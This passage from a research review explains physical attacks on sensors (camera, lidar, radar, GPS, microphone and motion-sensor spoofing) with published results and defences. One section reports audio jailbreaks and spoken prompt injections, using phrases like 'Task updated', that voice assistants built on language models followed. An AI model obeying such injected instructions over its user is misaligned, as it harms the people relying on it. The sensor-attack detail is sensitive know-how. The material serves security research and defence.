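An attacker can use radio waves to change chosen pixels in the image from a CCD, an older and more expensive type of sensor. A CCD passes the charge from its pixels one after another to a shared output, where each pixel's brightness is a voltage until the converter measures it. A radio signal that adds to this voltage at the right moment changes that pixel. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* reported control down to single pixels and used it to disrupt a barcode scanner. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues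 (2025) go further and inject any greyscale or colour image in normal light.

*GhostShot* is the best evidence that an attacker can insert a chosen object into an image, but it applies to few edge devices because it attacks CCD sensors. These are mainly in scientific and industrial cameras, while phones, cars and robots generally use CMOS sensors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka add that the *GhostShot* experiments used sensors without housings, which the signal reaches more easily.

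Only a handful of studies have produced a chosen false object. On CMOS cameras, the clearest physical case is in *Poltergeist*, which targeted a phone with a speaker 10 centimetres away. The traffic-light attack worked at a much greater distance, but it changed the colour of a real light. Nobody appears to have inserted a chosen new object into a moving car's camera image from the roadside.

### Moving cars, sunshine and different cameras

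Aiming at a moving camera is difficult but possible. In the roadside test in *Rolling Colors*, a person with a telescope and a tripod kept the laser on the camera in 77 of 88 attempts, from 40 to 80 metres away. The beam had spread to about 15 centimetres at 40 metres, which made aiming easier. Unsteady aim still reduced the success rate, and the attack worked in 25 of the 88 roadside attempts, compared with 23 of 27 trials with the laser fixed inside the car. The car drove at no more than 20 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would cover 40 metres in about three seconds instead of seven.

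An attacker using sound or radio doesn't need to aim carefully if the source travels with the camera, as in the phone and drone experiments, but does need access to the vehicle. Radio tests have mostly used distances of 2 to 20 centimetres, so a passer-by could get close enough to a doorbell or a parked robot, but hardly to a car in traffic.

Cameras use shorter exposures in daylight, which makes the stripes from a flashing light sharper. But each row then catches less of every flash, so the attacker needs a stronger light to compete with the sun. Short exposures also reduce the blur caused by tampering with the image stabiliser. Daylight does not protect against radio interference, which enters after the light-sensitive part of the camera.

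Automatic exposure doesn't reliably help against projected objects. When a bright beam enters the lens, the camera shortens its exposure, which darkens the real objects and can make a projected one stand out. Yan and colleagues found that coloured stripes could also upset a camera's colour balance and make it lose focus. The system can at least treat a sudden change in exposure as a sign that something is wrong.

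Differences between cameras are a more serious obstacle. In *Rolling Colors*, attacks on the Nexar software changed red to green 0% to 60% of the time across five cameras, and green to red 21% to 100% of the time. The attacker has to know the camera's frame rate to hold a stripe still, and even then cannot tell where in the frame it will fall. Sound and radio attacks also have to match the device, and the face-recognition study covered only one phone model. These differences protect an unusual camera better than a common one, since an attacker can buy a common model and practise on it.

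Manufacturers could block some of these attacks. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so a flash can't mark only some of them. Yan and colleagues propose keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in random order, which in their simulation scattered a stripe across the whole picture. Neither change would stop radio interference. Metal shielding weakens it, but the shielding needs openings for the lens and cable. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the interference in the permanently covered pixels that many sensors already have, which should stay dark whatever the camera is filming.

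## How can lidar, radar and satellite positioning be deceived?

Lidar and radar measure distance by sending out a signal and timing its echo. Satellite receivers calculate their position from the timing of signals sent by satellites. An attacker who delivers a convincing signal at the wrong moment can make any of these sensors report a false distance or position.

### False echoes

A lidar fires a laser pulse in a known direction and waits for the reflection. If the reflection returns after a time $t$, the object is at a distance of

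$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 10 metres away takes about 67 nanoseconds. If the road is empty but an attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, the lidar records a point at 10 metres. An error of one nanosecond moves that point by 15 centimetres.

The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions, and the resulting points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. An object detector then identifies cars and people in the point cloud. An attacker can add a false object by placing enough points in a suitable shape, or remove a real one by moving its points elsewhere. Both attacks work because a strong false pulse overrides the weaker real echo.

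*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) traces these attacks to 2015, when researchers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. The copies arrived later than a real reflection from the attacker's device, so a false object could never appear closer than the device. Later attackers overcame this limit by predicting the pulses. Older lidars fire on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the next will come and send a false echo that arrives before a real reflection from their device would.

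An attacker also has to make the detector register the false points as an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying false points to Baidu's Apollo software never produced an obstacle. A real car 7 metres ahead produced many more points, over a much wider area, than the attack could. Researchers therefore looked for small patterns of points that exploit weaknesses in the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes attacks meant to make the detector report a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead. In Apollo's simulator, a false car at that distance can make a fast-moving car brake hard.

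### Nine lidars instead of one

Nearly all of that work used a single lidar model from 2016, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models, six of them from a newer generation. They also used five detectors of three types: some divide space into small boxes, some work with individual points, and some do both.

With better optics and electronics, researchers could place more than 6,000 false points in the point cloud of a VLP-16 lidar. Earlier attacks had managed about 200, and imitating a nearby car convincingly takes about 2,000. The researchers could therefore draw a complete car or person without exploiting a weakness in the detector. Each point landed within roughly 10 centimetres of its target, though the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next.

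The researchers could not make chosen shapes appear in the output of any other lidar model they measured. Another older Velodyne fires two pulses at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars have one of two features that manufacturers added to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

**Random pulse timing** varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come and the false points scatter. In most of these lidars, the variation can move a point by many metres. The RoboSense Helios had the smallest variation, about 5 nanoseconds, which moves a point by 0.75 metres according to the formula above, although the team's simulations used 1.5 metres.

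**Pulse fingerprinting** marks each measurement so the lidar can recognise its own echo. The Hesai XT32 appears to do this by sending two pulses with a varying gap between them and ignoring echoes with the wrong gap. About 100 false points still got through because random pulses sometimes had the right gap.

The team then simulated a false car in front of the vehicle. Without random timing, the attack fooled the five detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. Random timing cut the average to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector. Fingerprinting helped much less, because 100 points are often enough for a detector to recognise a car.

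The detector's training data mattered even more than its design. With random timing, one detector reported the false car in only 10% of cases when trained on Apollo's data, but in every case when trained on the public nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps when a real car is mostly hidden and made that version harder to fool by removing points. Training a detector to ignore sparse groups of points therefore makes it less likely to report false objects, but makes real ones easier to hide.

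### The attack that still hid cars

Earlier removal attacks also depended on predicting the lidar's pulses, so they failed on all the newer models. Sato and colleagues found one that does not need to predict anything. Their high-frequency removal attack fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so that at least one false pulse arrives whenever the lidar is waiting for an echo. If the false pulses are a time $T$ apart, each real point moves to a random distance between zero and

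$$\frac{cT}{2}$$

An attack can turn a car's outline into scattered noise. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than ten seconds, in all 100 frames.

That experiment measured the attack's effect only on the detector. To find out what a self-driving system would do, the team simulated Apollo approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h and started the attack at different distances. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

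| Lidar | Relevant feature | Attack from 10 m | Attack from 15 m | Attack from 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | Random timing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began 10 metres away usually came too late to cause a collision, presumably because the simulated car was already braking. Random timing gave no protection at 18 metres. Fingerprinting prevented every collision, even though the attack fooled the detector in up to 32% of individual cases. The software tracks objects from frame to frame, so it can probably keep track of an object despite a few missed detections.

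Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses, but eye-safety limits cap the laser's power. Dividing the same energy among $N$ pulses reduces the lidar's range by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it. Random timing does not reduce range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future lidars.

### A car at 60 km/h

Those tests used stationary lidars at most 10 metres away. A roadside attacker also has to keep a narrow beam on a small sensor while the car approaches. Earlier tracking systems used an ordinary camera to find the lidar and lost it beyond about 5 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used an infrared camera instead, which detects the lidar's pulses. Their device could follow a car from 110 metres away.

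They also found a way around fingerprinting. A lidar has to accept echoes whose gap is slightly wrong, because no measurement is perfect. If it tolerates an error of $\tau$ and the attack pulses are a time $T$ apart, the chance that a false echo passes the check is about

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

Faster pulses therefore help, but they overheat the attacker's laser and weaken it. The new version of the attack fires at full speed only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, and the laser cools down in between. In a test with a stationary XT32, the lidar model that had prevented every simulated collision, the attack hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

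In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The next table shows how often the detectors missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. It includes "no attack" columns because the detectors sometimes missed the pedestrian even without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, attack | Random timing, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack |
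|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

With random timing, the attack hid the pedestrian almost all the way to 20 metres, the distance a car needs to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With fingerprinting, the effect is clear only beyond 30 metres, because between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The attack device sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses and did not fire. Sato and colleagues think a better receiver or a prediction from earlier frames could fix this.

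The team also made an older lidar detect a false wall in front of it at the same speed. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. A person was driving in all these tests, so no software could brake in response.

### A real crash, at 5 km/h

The same team then attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it kept going and hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

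This is the best evidence that a false lidar reading can control a real vehicle's brakes, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The lidar was an older model with predictable timing, and the detector only grouped nearby points. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at higher speed very likely. They have shown separately that the attack can hide a person from a fast car and that a vehicle will drive into what it can't detect, which supports their view, but nobody has combined the two in one test. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo also use proprietary lidar designs that the team could not examine.

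As with other sensor errors, the effect also has to last. According to the review of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues, a removal attack leads to a collision only if it continues without long breaks, takes effect close to the hidden object, and targets a vehicle that relies mainly on lidar. A false object doesn't have to last as long, because even a brief one may trigger hard braking. The benchmark *ATLAS* (2026) simulates both kinds of attack on more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives to test detectors that compare several frames.

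### Radio waves, mirrors and hidden software

Radio waves can enter a lidar's electronics through its housing, and because they spread out, they need less careful aim than a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports four effects from testing this attack on five commercial lidars.

The mildest effect of radio interference was an error of about 10 centimetres in the measured distances, which hardly affected the detectors. A carefully shaped signal could also add more than 16,000 false points to a VLP-16 lidar, including some in the shape of a pedestrian. The other two effects exploit the lidar's safety checks. A lidar monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor so that a fault does not leave the laser pointing at one spot, where it could injure somebody's eyes. Radio interference can disturb these internal sensors, and the lidar then either discards its points or switches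 off until somebody restarts it.

The team could switch off two models from 30 to 50 centimetres away, for example while a car waits at a red light. It could make objects disappear from up to 5.5 metres away, and at 1 metre the antenna could point up to 35 degrees to the side. With both cars moving at under 10 km/h, the team hid its own car from the detector in 87% of 500 frames. From the roadside, it succeeded in 84% of 200 frames while the other car turned.

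Jin and colleagues also tested only as far as the detector, not a complete self-driving car. The short range is a serious limit compared with the laser attack, but equipment costing under $200 achieved every effect except adding points. Shielding and filters would help, though all five lidars were finished products of a kind that manufacturers test for radio interference before sale.

A mirror can deceive a lidar without any electronics. It reflects the laser pulse in another direction, so the lidar may receive no echo from the mirror, or an echo from an object off to the side, which it places straight ahead. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows how to use mirrors to make objects appear or disappear in lidar data. This attack falls between a misleading scene and a false signal, because the mirror changes the scene but also makes the lidar report a distance to something that is not there.

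An attacker who can tamper with a car's lidar before a drive may not need to aim anything at the moving car for long. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malicious software that hides inside the sensor until a coded signal activates it. The attacker must first get the software into the lidar, and a dishonest supplier or repairer would be well placed to do this.

### Newer lidars

After a removal attack has scattered the lidar points, little is left to repair. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the scattered points as nearly random noise and proposes using the full light signal the sensor receives, before the lidar reduces it to points.

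A stronger fingerprint can prevent some of the damage. The experimental chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) varies the strength of its pulses as well as their timing. It measures distances of up to 120 metres, and the fingerprint protected 73% of the points under attack. In the driving tests at 60 km/h, the attack had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely, so protecting 73% of points would probably keep most objects visible. It might not stop an attacker from creating false objects, because some detectors recognise a car from ten points.

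Another type, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar, sends a continuous beam instead of pulses and compares the returning light with the light it is sending. Light from a different laser normally doesn't match, so engineers have long considered this type secure. The 2026 chip paper agrees that it has some natural resistance to deception, but calls it too expensive for many cars. Rezaei and Hussein (2022) are more sceptical, because car radars measure distance the same way and researchers have already deceived them.

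### How radar measures distance and speed

A car radar sends out chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already sending a higher frequency. The difference between the two shows how long the echo took. If the frequency rises at a rate $k$, an object at distance $d$ produces a difference of

$$f_b = \frac{2kd}{c}$$

Suppose the frequency rises by 2 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds, so the difference is 400 kilohertz.

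For speed, the radar compares successive chirps. An object that moves slightly closer between two chirps shifts the phase of the echo, meaning the position of its waves. At a speed $v$ and a radar frequency $f_0$, this amounts to a shift of

$$f_d = \frac{2 f_0 v}{c}$$

For a 24-gigahertz radar and an object approaching at 10 metres per second, this is only 1,600 hertz.

Older attacks on radar sent out imitation chirps, which required exact knowledge of the radar and precise timing. The radar could expose them by pausing, because the false signal would continue. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoided this with a device that receives the radar's own signal, changes its frequency slightly and sends it back, so the false echo stops when the radar pauses.

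In the example above, raising the echo's frequency by 200 kilohertz would halve the frequency difference and make an object at 30 metres appear to be at 15. This could also change the measured speed, but the attacker can correct that with a much smaller adjustment, because a shift of 1,600 hertz changes the speed by 10 metres per second and the distance by only 12 centimetres. The device also strengthens the echo when imitating a closer object, since real echoes are stronger from closer objects.

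Vennam and colleagues tested this outdoors with a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. With both devices stationary 30 metres apart, they made the distance appear shorter, the speed appear higher, or both. They then mounted the radar on a moving car and added 30 metres to the true distance and 2 metres per second to the true speed. The median error was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for speed, and the attack worked at over 100 metres.

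The experiment measured only the radar's output, with no braking system connected. Car radars also increasingly use frequencies between 76 and 81 gigahertz, so an attacker would need different hardware. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that another team tried five kinds of radar deception on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, including false signals meant to cause emergency braking and a lane change. If the survey describes the test correctly, researchers have tried radar attacks on a full-size vehicle, while the lidar crash involved a small development platform.

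False radar objects can also appear by accident. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) describes how radars in dense traffic share the same frequencies with little coordination, so one car's chirps can look like another's echoes. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to vary the chirps even if they do not expect an attack, just as lidar makers did with pulse timing. However, varying the chirps does not help much against a device that returns the radar's own signal.

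### Why satellite signals are easy to drown out

In GPS and similar systems, together called GNSS, receivers pick up satellite signals but send nothing back. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites, three to fix its position and a fourth to correct its inexpensive clock. An error of one microsecond in a signal's measured delay changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres.

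GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals arrive weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 1 kilometre away can match a satellite with about one 400-millionth of its power if nothing blocks the path. A jammer needs considerably more power than that, because receivers are good at finding a known code in noise, but a small battery-powered device is enough.

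Civilian GPS can be spoofed because its signal follows a public standard, so anyone can generate a signal in the right format. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) describes a method in which the false signal gradually overpowers the real one, and warns that ready-made spoofing devices are starting to appear. Steering a vehicle to a chosen place is harder than disrupting its navigation. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), the attacker often has to know the vehicle's position, planned route and destination.

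### What a false position does

A vehicle with a false position can still detect a pedestrian, because its cameras and lidar measure distances from the vehicle itself. Errors arise when the software combines those measurements with a map. If the position is 3 metres off to one side, a car parked at the kerb may appear to be in the lane, and the software may look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the picture. If the software wrongly calculates that the vehicle is a metre too far to the left, it will steer a metre to the right, out of a lane the vehicle was following correctly.

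*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) distinguishes three ways to mislead a vehicle about its position or movement. The attacker can shift the position in many small steps in the same direction, which are much harder to notice than one big jump, so that the vehicle takes wrong turns and ends up somewhere else. The attacker can also make a stationary vehicle appear to move, which may cause unsafe reactions when it sets off, or make a moving vehicle appear stationary, which may make it stop suddenly or turn dangerously at a junction.

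These are possible outcomes, and they depend on how much the vehicle relies on satellite positioning. Most self-driving systems also estimate their position from wheel sensors, motion sensors and lidar, which exposes a sudden jump in the satellite position. But according to the 2026 study of GNSS spoofing, an attacker can choose a false path that fits both the road network and the vehicle's real movements. The study cites FusionRipper, an attack on positioning systems that combine several sensors.

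Lidar is not a fully independent check either. A robot can find its position by matching its point cloud to a map, and false points can make it match the wrong place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) guides the attack with a score for how vulnerable this matching is to false points. It reports the first successful attack of this kind on a real lidar-equipped robot during a long drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) uses false points that change as the robot moves, so the attack depends less on the surroundings.

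## How can microphones and motion sensors be deceived?

Microphones and motion sensors both contain a tiny moving part and a circuit that turns its movement into a voltage. In a microphone, the part is a thin membrane that bends with sound, and in an accelerometer it is a small mass on springs that shifts with acceleration. An attacker can move the part with something the sensor wasn't designed to measure, or create the voltage without moving the part.

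### How ultrasound turns into speech

People hear frequencies up to about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. A voice assistant does not need higher frequencies, so its circuits filter them out before digitising the signal. This does not stop an ultrasonic attack, because the microphone produces a copy of the attacker's command in the audible range before the signal reaches the filter.

An ideal microphone's voltage would be proportional to the incoming sound, $x$. Real microphones and amplifiers distort it slightly, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the distortion as a squared term:

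$$v = Ax + Bx^2$$

Here $B$ is small. The attacker takes a recorded voice, $m(t)$, and uses it to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f$:

$$x(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Every frequency in this sound is too high for people to hear. But $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, so squaring the sound gives

$$x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + m(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m(t))^2\cos(4\pi f t)$$

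The filter removes the original ultrasound in $Ax$ and the last term, which lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency. The constant $\tfrac{1}{2}$ makes no sound. This leaves $B(m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2)$, the spoken command plus some distortion, which the assistant receives even though nobody in the room heard it. If $m(t)$ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the distortion is at most a tenth as strong as the speech.

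Zhang and colleagues tried silent voice commands on 16 models of phones, computers, smart speakers and other devices, which ran seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. The commands worked on nearly all of them. They started a video call, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The range was short, from 2 to 175 centimetres, and noise reduced the success rate. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise.

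Because $B$ is small, a longer range needs much louder ultrasound. But at high power, the attacker's speaker distorts the signal in the same way and plays the command aloud. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports successful attacks on an Android phone at 3 metres and on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres, the latter in 80% of attempts. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes how other researchers reached 7.6 metres by splitting the signal among many speakers, so that each produced little distortion. In *SUAD* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues sent ultrasonic commands through solid material instead of air, which gets the commands past barriers.

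The most direct remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. One phone in the 2017 tests, the iPhone 6 Plus, came close. It accepted no silent commands and responded to the silent wake phrase only from 2 centimetres away. Software can also look for traces of the distortion. Zhang and colleagues' classifier sorted all its test recordings correctly, but there were only 14, all of synthetic voices. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports that such detectors give unstable results because microphones differ. It also says that equipment that cancels the attacker's ultrasound is more effective, but bulky and limited in range. The *SUAD* team proposes a related defence, a device that emits its own ultrasound to scramble silent commands without affecting ordinary speech.

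### Light and radio waves

A microphone needs an opening for sound, and light can enter through it. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at this opening and varied its brightness in step with a recorded voice. The light frees electric charge in the microphone's chip, much as a laser does in a fault attack, and the amplifier boosts the resulting current as if it came from the membrane. The light also seems to make the membrane vibrate. When the team covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip no longer had an effect, but light on the membrane still did. The resin that some manufacturers already use is therefore only a partial remedy.

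All 17 devices in the study accepted commands sent by laser. Two smart speakers, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus, responded from 110 metres away, the full length of the test corridor, to a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer. Phones and tablets needed a stronger laser and responded only from 5 to 20 metres. In a more realistic test, the team stood in a bell tower and controlled a Google Home 75 metres away, behind a double-glazed window.

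The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and a steady aim. The owner may notice the spot of light or hear the device's spoken reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, though the team tried one only at 30 centimetres. The attacker can also first tell the device to turn its volume down so that its replies are harder to hear.

The laser hit only one of each device's several microphones, and none of the devices checked whether the others had picked up the same voice. Such a check would be a cheap defence. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes another, which looks for marks the laser leaves in the recording. No published study appears to have repeated the long-range experiment on the smart speakers now on sale, so it is unclear how many of them have either defence.

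Radio waves can induce false signals in a microphone's wiring, as they can in camera cables. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used radio waves to send commands to smartphones through the cable of a plugged-in headset. If the radio signal's strength follows a recorded voice, distortion in the phone's amplifier can recover the speech, as it can with ultrasound. A filter against ultrasonic sound would not stop this. The built-in microphone of a smart speaker has much shorter wiring, which should pick up less of the signal, and there is much less published evidence for radio attacks than for those using ultrasound or light.

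### Why speaker recognition helps so little

The products that Sugawara and colleagues tested fell well short of obeying only their owner's voice, a restriction that would seem to defeat all three attacks. Smart speakers had voice recognition turned off by default. When it was on, it stopped strangers from buying things but not from unlocking doors.

Phones and tablets checked the speaker's voice only for the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri". A phone trained on a woman's voice carried out commands in a man's voice after hearing the wake phrase in hers. The wake phrase was not hard to imitate, since the team found a match for each of their four phones and tablets among only 18 English voices from an online speech generator. In the *DolphinAttack* tests, an iPhone trained on one synthetic voice responded to 35 of 89 others.

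Some devices asked for a spoken PIN before sensitive actions. One popular smart lock allowed unlimited wrong guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in 36 hours.

These results are from 2017 and 2020, and manufacturers may have fixed the individual flaws since then. But computer-generated voices have improved, and a voice check can't protect a household device that is supposed to accept commands from guests.

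### Assistants that use language models

Older voice assistants recognised short commands and carried out a limited set of actions. Newer ones pass speech to a large language model, which can follow long instructions and may operate several apps in turn. An attacker therefore has more to gain from a hidden message, but the message has to be longer, and an ultrasonic channel distorts speech enough to make long messages hard to recognise.

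In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) got around this by measuring how the path from speaker to microphone distorts speech and altering the recording in advance to compensate. The result was clear enough for whole paragraphs and needed only an ordinary loudspeaker, such as a laptop's. They used it for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the best case for the attacker, a commercial model refused only 6% of the time, and its answers scored 0.925 out of 1 for how specific and convincing they were. In a user study, people could not tell background sound containing the attack from background sound without it.

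Ling and colleagues chose jailbreaks as their test case, but an attacker who wants forbidden answers has little reason to send a jailbreak to a stranger's phone when they can use their own. The more worrying finding is that long, precise messages get through at all, because the same channel could carry instructions to send a file or change a setting, as the paper points out.

Their signal also lies partly below 20 kilohertz, because ordinary speakers can't play much above that. A microphone that blocked everything above 20 kilohertz would therefore still pick up some of it. But *DolphinAttack* had avoided frequencies just under 20 kilohertz because children can hear them, so the attack may be easier to notice in a family home than in a study with adult participants.

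Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied attacks made while the user is already talking to the assistant. A check on the wake phrase doesn't help then, because the real owner has just said it. The attacker plays a second voice over the owner's, beginning with a phrase such as "Task updated" so that the model treats what follows as a new instruction. The team tried 10 versions of the attack on 11 models that accept speech and can use tools. Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instruction 69% of the time on average.

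That figure is weak evidence about silent attacks, because most of the ten versions were audible. Some sounded like noise or whispering, and others used very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language. The team also tested the models with simulated tools, and a real product might ask for confirmation before sending money. But they confirmed that selected attacks worked on a Doubao AI phone, a commercial product with a built-in assistant. Volunteers found some of the injected instructions hard to notice or understand.

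Liu and colleagues reject stored voice profiles as a defence, because many assistants serve several people and attackers can imitate voices. Their alternative separates overlapping voices and compares them. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when several people were talking.

### How sound moves a motion sensor

An accelerometer works out the acceleration, $a$, from how far its mass, $M$, has moved on its springs:

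$$a = -\frac{kd}{M}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the springs and $d$ the displacement. The calculation gives the same answer whether the device has really accelerated or a sound wave has pushed the mass. Most sounds hardly move it. At the mass's resonant frequency, however, each wave arrives in time with the last swing, and many weak pushes add up to a large movement, as they do for a child on a swing. The attacks on camera stabilisers use the same effect in gyroscopes, which measure rotation.

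An accelerometer's resonant frequency is typically several thousand hertz, far higher than the frequency of any movement of a phone or robot. A vibration at that frequency can still register as ordinary movement, because the software has only a series of separate readings, which can make a fast vibration look slow. This effect is called aliasing.

Suppose the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second while a sound shakes the mass at 5,010 hertz. Reading number $i$ comes at time $i/1000$, when the vibration has the value

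$$\sin\left(2\pi \cdot 5010 \cdot \tfrac{i}{1000}\right) = \sin\left(2\pi \cdot 5i + 2\pi \cdot \tfrac{10i}{1000}\right) = \sin\left(2\pi \cdot 10 \cdot \tfrac{i}{1000}\right)$$

Between two readings, the mass completes five full swings and a hundredth of another. The full swings don't affect the readings because a sine wave repeats after every cycle, so the readings are the same as those from a device swaying gently ten times a second. If the mass swung at 5,000 hertz, it would be at the same point of its swing at every reading, and the software would register a constant acceleration.

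To prevent aliasing, designers normally put a filter before the converter to remove frequencies above half the sampling rate, here 500 hertz. The attack works when that filter lets some of the vibration through.

### How much control the attacker gets

In 2017, *WALNUT*, by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers with a speaker 10 centimetres away. The filter was too weak to stop aliasing in 15 models, and the amplifier distorted the signal in 13. A strong vibration exceeds the amplifier's range, and if the amplifier cuts off more of one side of the swing than the other, the signal's average is no longer zero. The filter then smooths the vibration into a steady false acceleration. The three models with neither problem were all made for cars.

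To show how precisely they could control the readings, the team made a graph of them spell "WALNUT". Control through aliasing lasted only a second or two on digital sensors, and up to about 30 seconds on sensors whose readings came at very regular intervals. Control through the amplifier fault lasted as long as the sound did.

Small timing errors matter because aliasing magnifies them. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a gyroscope that takes 200 readings a second and vibrates at 20,000 hertz, exactly 100 times as fast. If the sampling rate drifts by 0.01 readings a second, the false signal shifts by $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ hertz, so a steady false rotation becomes one that swings back and forth once a second.

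Tu and colleagues found ways to shift a device's calculated heading even when the false signal swings back and forth. Software calculates the heading by adding up the gyroscope's readings over time. If a false reading alternates between 10 degrees per second to the right and 10 to the left, for half a second each, the heading returns to where it started. If the attacker plays the sound more softly during the second half, so that the reading is only 4 degrees per second to the left, the heading moves 3 degrees to the right in every cycle. A second method changes the pitch slightly just before the signal would reverse, so that the false reading stays in the same direction.

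Researchers tested the effect of sound on 25 finished products without opening them or reading their sensors. Sound affected 23 of the devices, and the researchers could control 17 in some way. They drove the motors of self-balancing scooters, turned the view in virtual-reality systems and gave Google Maps a false direction of travel.

An attacker can do more damage to a drone with much less control. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, the earliest of these experiments, Son, Shin and colleagues found that 7 of 15 gyroscope models resonated in response to sound. They then attached a speaker to each of two home-built drones, 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. One drone crashed in all 20 trials because its software corrected for violent movements that were not happening, swinging the rotors between their highest and lowest speeds. The other kept flying normally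 because its gyroscope gave false readings only for turns to the left or right, which the drone also measured with a magnetic compass.

| Study | Tested | Affected | Control over the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 15 gyroscope models | 7 | Random disturbance only |
| Trippel and colleagues | 20 accelerometer models | 17 | Chosen readings, for seconds in some models and indefinitely in 13 |
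| Tu and colleagues | 25 finished devices | 23 | Steering in a chosen direction in 17 |

Distance is the main weakness of this evidence. Son and colleagues calculated that a very powerful sound source could bring down the first drone from about 37 metres, but they did not test this, and keeping a beam of sound on a flying drone would be difficult. But the attacker may not need to be close if the device has its own speaker. Trippel and colleagues played a music file on a phone whose tilt controlled a toy car, and the sound drove the car forwards and backwards. They also used a separate speaker to add 2,100 false steps to a Fitbit in 40 minutes.

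### What better sensors leave open

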